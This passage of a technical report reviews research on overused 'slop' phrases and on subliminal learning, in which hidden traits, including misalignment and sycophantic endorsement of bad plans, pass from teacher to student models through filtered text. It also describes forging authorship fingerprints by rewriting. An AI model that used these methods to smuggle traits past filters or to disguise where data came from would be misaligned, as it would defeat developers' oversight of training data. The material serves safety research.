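4. **Group close variants before counting.** Examples are "Kaelen Voss" with "Kaelen Thorne", an em dash with a double hyphen, and "not X but Y" with "more than an X".
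5. **Compare the gain with the loss.** If a ban removes 100 uses of overused phrases per million words and new ones add 20, it has displaced a fifth of the problem and solved the rest.
6. **Repeat the check in each language.** Tiber was Gemma's most common name in English but didn't appear among its top names in Spanish or French. On average, only about 9% of the names on any two languages' combined top-50 lists were on both.
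7. **Read some of the text.** A count won't show that the new names sound invented or that a character's surname appears in every sentence.

If the new profile contains serious replacements, the developer can add them to the banlist and start again. Each round will probably bring smaller gains than the last. The developer can reasonably stop once the remaining growth is no larger than the difference between the two profiles of the original model.

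### Zero or the human rate

For some phrases, a target of zero is nearly the same as a target of the human rate. For example, human novelists almost never name a character Elara.

Features that people use regularly shouldn't be suppressed entirely, because their absence can mark text as machine-written as much as their overuse can. Opus 5.5 now uses em dashes far less often than the human writers in Graphite's sample. The Economist found that models also use fewer commas and semicolons than people do and hardly any parentheses. It suggests looking for sparse punctuation as a sign of machine writing.

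The human rate is hard to pin down. In the Spanish register that Mozo Quesada and colleagues used, 12.3% of people have the first name María and 5.5% have José. The five most common names alone give two random people a 2% chance of sharing a first name, twice the rate that strict speculative naming produced when counted the same way. But among American babies born in 2008, no name was given to more than 0.7%, so the chance is below 1%. Novelists also don't pick names at random from a register, and they often avoid giving two characters the same name.

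Mozo Quesada and colleagues suggest the strict version for removing favorite names and the moderate one for getting close to natural levels of repetition. They didn't measure repetition in human fiction, and they leave open how much repetition to aim for. The best baseline would be stories that people wrote for the same prompts. Without such stories, a developer could have a program fill the placeholders with names from a suitable register, choosing common names more often. This wouldn't require a second request to the model, but it might give a medieval knight a modern name.

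A model can match the average human rate for a phrase and still overuse it in individual texts. Suppose people use a phrase about once per essay. A model that uses it ten times in one essay and never in the next nine has the same average, but a reader of the first essay will notice the repetition. Developers should therefore compare the model's counts per text with those in human writing, as well as the overall rates.

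## Checking whether inherited traits survive the removal of visible phrases

A developer who trains a new model on an older model's stories can first remove every use of the name "Elara". But the older model may also have dispositions that counting phrases would not reveal, such as a tendency to agree with users who are wrong. Whether cleaning the stories keeps such a disposition out of the new model depends on how the disposition is related to the removed phrases.

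The visible phrases and the inherited traits may be unrelated. On this isolated-habit hypothesis, the old model writes "Elara" only because the name was common in its fine-tuning data, and the habit isn't tied to any wider disposition. A student trained on the original stories would pick up the name but no wider disposition, and a student trained on stories with such phrases removed would pick up neither.

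The phrase and the disposition may instead share a cause, as when OpenAI's reward for playfulness made its models mention goblins and other odd creatures. In that case, a student model trained on stories with the phrase removed would stop using the phrase but acquire the disposition as strongly as before.

The phrases may instead help teach the student the disposition. If so, scrubbing them would weaken the disposition more than changing the same number of ordinary phrases would.

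The best evidence comes from experiments on subliminal learning, which show how much a student model can learn from text that looks clean. They don't settle the question, because the researchers planted the traits, usually a preference for some animal, and none of the experiments described here removed slop phrases and then measured a trait.

### Traits in lists of numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning in 2025, and *Nature* published a later version of their paper in 2026. In their best-known experiment, they told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any answer that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. Gisler and colleagues report that the students chose the owl as their favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Traits also passed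 to students through computer code and step-by-step math solutions. Teachers that earlier fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned passed on their misalignment through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models that started from different random weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarizes their mathematical explanation. If the teacher and student started from the same weights, and certain other conditions hold, training the student on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in the teacher's direction.

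A simplified case shows why the subject of the text doesn't matter. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount δ, which gives it the trait. On any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about Jδ, where J is the matrix that converts small changes in weights into changes in output. If the student takes one training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by ηJᵀJδ, where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between this movement and δ is

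δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖²,

which can't be negative. The student therefore moves toward the teacher, or at worst sideways, whether the input is about owls or lighthouses. A student that started from other weights has a different J, and its outputs differ from the teacher's for many unrelated reasons, so nothing guarantees a positive overlap.

Skills can pass from teacher to student in the same way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) had a teacher that counted letters with 97.6% accuracy answer general instructions, then trained a copy of the teacher's original model on those answers. The copy's letter-counting accuracy rose by 16.8 percentage points, while a control copy trained on the original model's own answers stayed at 26.6%. A student built on a different base model gained almost nothing, scoring 9.5% against 9.3% for its control.

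### Text that contradicts the preference

Lists of numbers are very different from stories, but in Gisler and colleagues' dolphin experiment the teacher only reworded English sentences, which is closer to what a developer does when cleaning prose. A preference for eagles also passed on clearly, but the gains for elephants and wolves were only 2.6 and 2.1 percentage points, and the 3.6-point gain for owls could be due to chance.

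The researchers then had the teachers paraphrase insults to their favorite animals, such as a sentence calling dolphins vicious bullies. They compared students of these teachers with students of a neutral teacher that had paraphrased the same sentences:

| Teacher's favorite | Unrelated sentences | Hostile sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 points | +18.1 points |
| Eagle | +11.1 points | +12.8 points |

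Student models trained on thousands of insults to dolphins came to favor dolphins more, apparently because a teacher model that favored dolphins had worded the insults. Frequent mentions of dolphins can't explain this, because students of the neutral teacher named the dolphin 34.4% of the time, up from 31.8% before training, a difference small enough to be chance.

The teachers might have softened the insults when paraphrasing them, so a second model checked for this. Among the paraphrases it flagged, the researchers found seven softened or reversed sentences about dolphins, or 0.3% of the accepted sample, and two about eagles. They also looked for telltale words in the paraphrases of unrelated sentences. "Wave" appeared five times in the dolphin-loving teacher's text and once in the neutral teacher's, but each use suited its sentence. People didn't systematically check the paraphrases, so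 subtle differences in meaning may remain.

These results show a weakness in filters based on a text's subject. They are less informative about slop phrases, because the filters did not remove the teacher's habitual wording. If a teacher with a preference for dolphins used certain stock phrases slightly more often than a neutral one, those phrases could have carried the preference.

### Looking for the tokens responsible

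In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues tried to find which parts of the text transmit a trait. They looked at divergence tokens, the tokens where teacher models with different preferences would have chosen differently. These made up only about 5% to 18% of the data but were usually enough to pass on the preference.

This suggests a test for slop that takes little compute. A developer could mark the divergence tokens in a teacher's stories and count how many fall inside slop phrases. If slop phrases contain 2% of all tokens but 30% of the divergence tokens (invented figures), scrubbing them might remove much of the signal. If they contain 2% of both, scrubbing would probably remove little of it.

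Finding divergence tokens requires several teachers with different traits, which a developer usually doesn't have, but data attribution needs only the trained model. It estimates how much each example contributed to a behavior by comparing the weight change the example produces with the change that would make the behavior more likely. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested three such methods in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* on number lists, with three small models and three animals per model.

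The best method, EK-FAC, sometimes worked very well. In one Qwen model, training on only the top-ranked 10% of tokens passed on a preference for dogs as strongly as training on all of them, but the ranking was much less useful for elephants. Ranking whole examples instead of tokens was even less reliable. For three of the nine combinations of model and animal, students trained on the highest-ranked tenth of the examples showed no clear difference from students trained on the lowest-ranked tenth. Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent reason why the method worked in some cases and failed in others.

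Attribution also requires knowing which behavior to look for. To find data that makes a model love dogs, the program needs examples of answers that favor dogs, so it can't help a developer who has no reason to suspect the preference. The post *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* says that another countermeasure also works only when the trait is known, and that no method can yet reliably predict which traits a training run will pass on.

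### What the student learns

The weight-based explanation doesn't directly cover the owl experiment, because that teacher got its preference from a system prompt, with no change to its weights. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) extend the explanation to prompts, arguing that one such as "You love cats" acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's activations. PASTA removes the same kind of vector to make a model's style less recognizable.

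To find the teacher's vector, they ran the same model with and without the preference prompt and averaged the difference:

*v*_teacher = average of [*h*(preference prompt + *x*) − *h*(neutral prompt + *x*)],

where *h* is the activation and *x* is a request for numbers. They then tested whether this vector was responsible for the transfer. When they removed it from the cat-loving teacher as it wrote numbers, students acquired almost none of the preference. When they added it to a model with no preference prompt, that model's numbers passed the preference on.

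Fine-tuning shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction. Undoing this shift removed more than half of the student's preference, so the vector explains much of the preference, but not all of it. The same pattern appeared when the teachers wrote code or paraphrases.

The vector also helps predict which preferences will transfer. Across 16 animals, the more often adding an animal's vector made a model name that animal, the more often students named it after training (correlation 0.75). The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the model's answers, and students didn't acquire those preferences.

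On this account, a vector for loving cats affects everything the model writes. It makes cats a more likely topic, but it also slightly changes choices that have nothing to do with cats, such as the next number in a list. A filter can remove mentions of cats but not these other changes. A student with the same base model can imitate them by learning the vector, which also makes it love cats.

This is the clearest available mechanism for the shared-cause hypothesis. If a vector for whimsy makes a model write "goblin" and also affects thousands of small word choices, deleting the word leaves most of the evidence from which a student model could learn whimsy. But nobody has shown that ordinary slop phrases come from such a vector.

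### The case that LoRA is to blame

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artifact of training with LoRA adapters. They found that students acquired the teacher's preference only when the adapters had an intermediate rank. In Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead. Blank and colleagues also found no effect from full training in three models. If this held generally, developers who train all of a model's weights would face little risk of subliminal learning.

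However, Tang and colleagues did produce subliminal learning while training all the weights of a small model, Pythia-160M. They also produced it with plain gradient descent, although Blank and colleagues had concluded that the effect in language models requires an optimizer such as Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. In the two studies that found no effect from full training, most of the students had only 10,000 examples. Full training may need more data or a different learning rate, so LoRA seems to make subliminal learning easier without being essential to it.

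Nief and colleagues' finding about prompts matters more in practice. They fine-tuned Qwen on numbers generated by a model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that told Qwen it was ChatGPT. The fine-tuned model named the wolf in 97.9% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, 13.0% with an empty prompt, and 0.9% with Qwen's usual prompt. They consider the effect too fragile to pass on behavior reliably. But a developer who tested the model with only its usual prompt would have found no sign of a preference that appeared in almost every answer under the ChatGPT prompt.

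### Students with a different base

A developer could avoid the problem by choosing a teacher from another model family if transfer really required a shared base. The results on this are mixed. Tang and colleagues used small models whose developers had released several versions, differing in their starting weights, the order of their training data or the data itself. They trained many students on number lists and compared them with control students that had learned from an unbiased model's numbers. The table shows how many students had a stronger preference than every control, and the median gain among those students:

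| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and data | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

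Traits can therefore transfer between models that don't share a base, but the transfer is usually far weaker. The strongest cross-model results in Pythia also tended to come after long training that damaged the student's general language ability, so they may overstate how much would transfer in a normal training run.

Larger models show a similar gap. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model with a preference for cats generated a million lists of numbers. A Qwen student trained on these lists named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student trained on the same lists named it in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training.

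Traits seem to pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that normal-looking text passed on positive sentiment about Catholicism, New York City and Stalin. Gisler and colleagues object that hints of the subject remained in that text despite filtering, so part of the effect may be ordinary learning from content. Of these experiments, the one in *Phantom Transfer* (2026) is the closest to scrubbing. Rewording the whole dataset before training weakened a planted trait only slightly, even though the teacher and student models came from different companies.

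### Could word frequencies carry a trait?

The best evidence for the carrier hypothesis is another experiment by Tang and colleagues. They counted how often a biased teacher began its answer with each number, then filled new lists with numbers drawn at random in those proportions. This removed any pattern in the order of the numbers and kept only their frequencies. The random lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

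Earlier experiments had suggested the opposite. Cloud and colleagues shuffled a teacher's numbers across all its answers, which also keeps their frequencies, and found that much less of the preference passed to GPT-4.1 nano. Schrodi and colleagues found the same in Qwen and Gemma. How much frequencies matter evidently depends on the model.

A slop fingerprint is also a list of frequencies. If word frequencies in stories can carry a disposition, as number frequencies do in Pythia, lowering the overused words to human rates would remove part of the signal. But a fingerprint covers only the 200 most overused entries, and a disposition could also show in tiny changes in how often thousands of ordinary words appear, none of which would reach a banlist.

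Filtering the text doesn't prevent a student from inheriting traits when it learns directly from the teacher's probabilities. Tang and colleagues tested a version of this training in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, even though the researchers had screened the text for bears. In one experiment, they also left all animal names out of the training calculation, which sharply reduced the transfer but didn't always eliminate it. Developers who train this way would have to exclude slop phrases from the probabilities as well as the text, and even that might not be enough.

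### Identifying the source after rewording

Slop phrases can help show where a text came from. To see how much of this information survives rewording, researchers train a classifier to guess which model wrote a passage, then test it on paraphrases. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) did this with five commercial models. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (Armstrong, 2026) used seven models writing about financial risk. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) used eight models from different families and also removed formatting, capital letters and punctuation from the paraphrases.

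| Study | Original text | Reworded text | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 97.1% | 91.4% | 20% |
| Armstrong | 98.7% | 53.1% | 14% |
| Modarres and colleagues | 81.4% | 55.9% | 12.5% |

The large gap between the first two results probably comes from how the researchers trained their classifiers. Sun and colleagues used paraphrased text, while Armstrong used only originals. When Armstrong added examples of the rewriting methods to the training data, a similar classifier reached more than 99%. Paraphrasing hides the source from a classifier trained only on originals, but it doesn't remove the information that identifies the source.

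Most of that information is in the choice of words. Sun and colleagues shuffled the words of each answer into random order, and their classifier still identified the model that wrote it 88.9% of the time. When another model summarized each answer in one paragraph, the classifier was still right 58.1% of the time.

These markers also pass to students. Sun and colleagues trained two copies of a Qwen model, one on Llama's answers and one on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the two apart with 98.9% accuracy. A student still differs detectably from its teacher, however. Modarres and colleagues could tell a small Llama-based student from its Llama teacher about 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

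Classifiers can also be confidently wrong. Armstrong tested one that could decline to answer when its confidence was low. After a model rewrote the passages in the style of human financial reports, the classifier named a single wrong source for 41% of them. In *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (2026), a small model rewrote texts so that classifiers attributed 47% to 70% of them to a different, chosen model. A classifier's attribution of edited text is therefore weak evidence of which source produced it.

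### Keeping records and testing the teacher

Scrubbing visible phrases from a bad dataset can make it harder to recognize. Suppose a contractor sells a developer 10,000 stories that people supposedly wrote. If a few hundred of the heroines were named Elara, the developer would see that the claim was false. Similarly, the name "Dr. Elena Rodriguez" turned up in models fine-tuned on Claude's text. If the contractor has replaced the names, the developer needs a classifier that still works after this kind of editing, and may not think to use one.

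Developers who scrub their own data should therefore keep the original text and record the exact model, system prompt, sampling settings and every filter or rewriting model they used. The system prompt is easy to forget but essential. In Gisler and colleagues' experiments, the dolphin-loving teacher and the neutral teacher were both GPT-4.1 nano, so the model's name alone couldn't distinguish them.

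Gisler and colleagues suggest testing the teacher directly for unwanted traits, since a filter may not find them in its text. The test has to use the system prompt that the teacher had when it wrote the stories. Testing GPT-4.1 nano without the dolphin prompt would have missed the trait that its students acquired.

A teacher's test score still doesn't determine how much of a trait its students will inherit. Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference for bears by training them on documents that mentioned it. Moving those statements from the end of each document to the beginning left the teachers' preference about equally strong, but their students acquired much less of it. The developer should therefore also know what data the teacher was trained on, and should test the student whatever the teacher's score.

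Knowing a text's source doesn't show whether the text is good to train on. Armstrong retrained a model on its own text for three rounds, keeping half of the text each time. One rule kept passages that a source classifier could not easily attribute, and the other kept passages that a separate model could easily predict. The resulting models got worse at about the same rate, although the experiment was too small to detect modest differences.

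Mixing text from several teachers is a promising precaution, since Schrodi and colleagues found that it mostly suppressed the transfer of a preference. It would also dilute any one teacher's slop phrases.

### A decisive test

Deciding between the three hypotheses requires an experiment that removes the phrases and then measures a disposition. Suppose a company wants to train its next model on stories written by its current one. The numbers in this example are invented.

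The company first makes two teachers from the same model. It rewards one for encouraging answers, and this teacher begins to endorse bad business plans and to overuse the phrase "a quiet strength" in its stories. The other teacher gets the same amount of training with a reward that doesn't favor encouragement. The phrase and the disposition should come from the same reward. If the company instead told a model to love owls, the model's usual slop phrases would be unrelated to owls, and removing them would be unlikely to affect the preference.

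Both teachers write 10,000 stories from the same prompts. The company discards stories in which anyone judges a plan or gives advice, then prepares three versions of each collection:

- the original stories;
- scrubbed stories, in which a program replaces every phrase on either teacher's slop fingerprint with an alternative from a fixed list;
- randomly edited stories, in which the same program replaces an equal number of ordinary phrases.

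The random edits show how much any editing disturbs the transfer. A program should make the replacements, because a language model might add its own traits.

The company then trains fresh copies of the original model and of a model from another family on each version. It shows every student 1,000 flawed business plans and counts how many the student endorses. It repeats the test with several system prompts, including the one from training, because the wolf preference barely appeared under the wrong prompt.

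Counting endorsements also avoids a weakness of the animal experiments. As *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes, a student whose teacher prefers owls may answer "owl" because it also prefers them or only because it has become more likely to mention owls in general. A student that mentions encouragement more often wouldn't necessarily approve a bad plan. The company should also include some good plans, to check whether the student has become less critical or just gives more positive answers to everything.

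Suppose students of the neutral teacher endorse 20% of the flawed plans and students of the encouraging teacher endorse 38%. The inherited effect is then 18 percentage points. For students with the same base as the teacher, the hypotheses predict results like these:

| Hypothesis | Original stories | Random edits | Scrubbed stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated habit | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points |
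| Shared cause | 18 points | 17 points | 17 points |
| Phrases as carriers | 18 points | 17 points | 6 points |

In the last row, scrubbing removes 11 points more than random editing does, about two-thirds of the effect. The other 6 points would have to come from something besides the scrubbed phrases, so a real result could easily support two hypotheses at once. Zeros in the first row would rule out only the transfer of this disposition, so the company would need to repeat the test for any others it cares about.

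One student per condition isn't enough. Nief and colleagues found that the strength of the effect varied more when they generated new number lists than when they retrained on the same lists, so the company should have the teachers write new collections for each repetition. With two teachers, three versions, two student bases and six repetitions, it would train 72 students.

If results vary between repetitions with a standard deviation of 4 points, the average of six repetitions in each condition has a standard error of 4/√6, or about 1.6 points. Comparing scrubbing with random editing involves four such averages, two for each teacher, so the standard error doubles to about 3.3 points. The 95% margin of error is then roughly 6.4 points. A gap of 11 points would be convincing, but detecting a gap of 4 would take about 16 repetitions.

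Student models built on a different base model from the teacher's are harder to study because they probably inherit less. If the original stories raised their endorsements by only 3 points, it would take about 28 repetitions to distinguish even complete removal of the effect from noise. It might be better for the company to start with a trait that it already knows can transfer between the two model families.

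The company could use a final group of students to test suppressing the phrases after training instead of scrubbing the stories. It could take students that learned from the encouraging teacher's original stories, train them with FTPO to avoid "a quiet strength", and show them the business plans again. Their endorsements may change little, because FTPO adjusts only a model's last layers, while Schrodi and colleagues found that training a single early layer was enough for a student to acquire a preference. If the students stop using the phrase but still endorse 38% of the flawed plans, the training has left the disposition intact.
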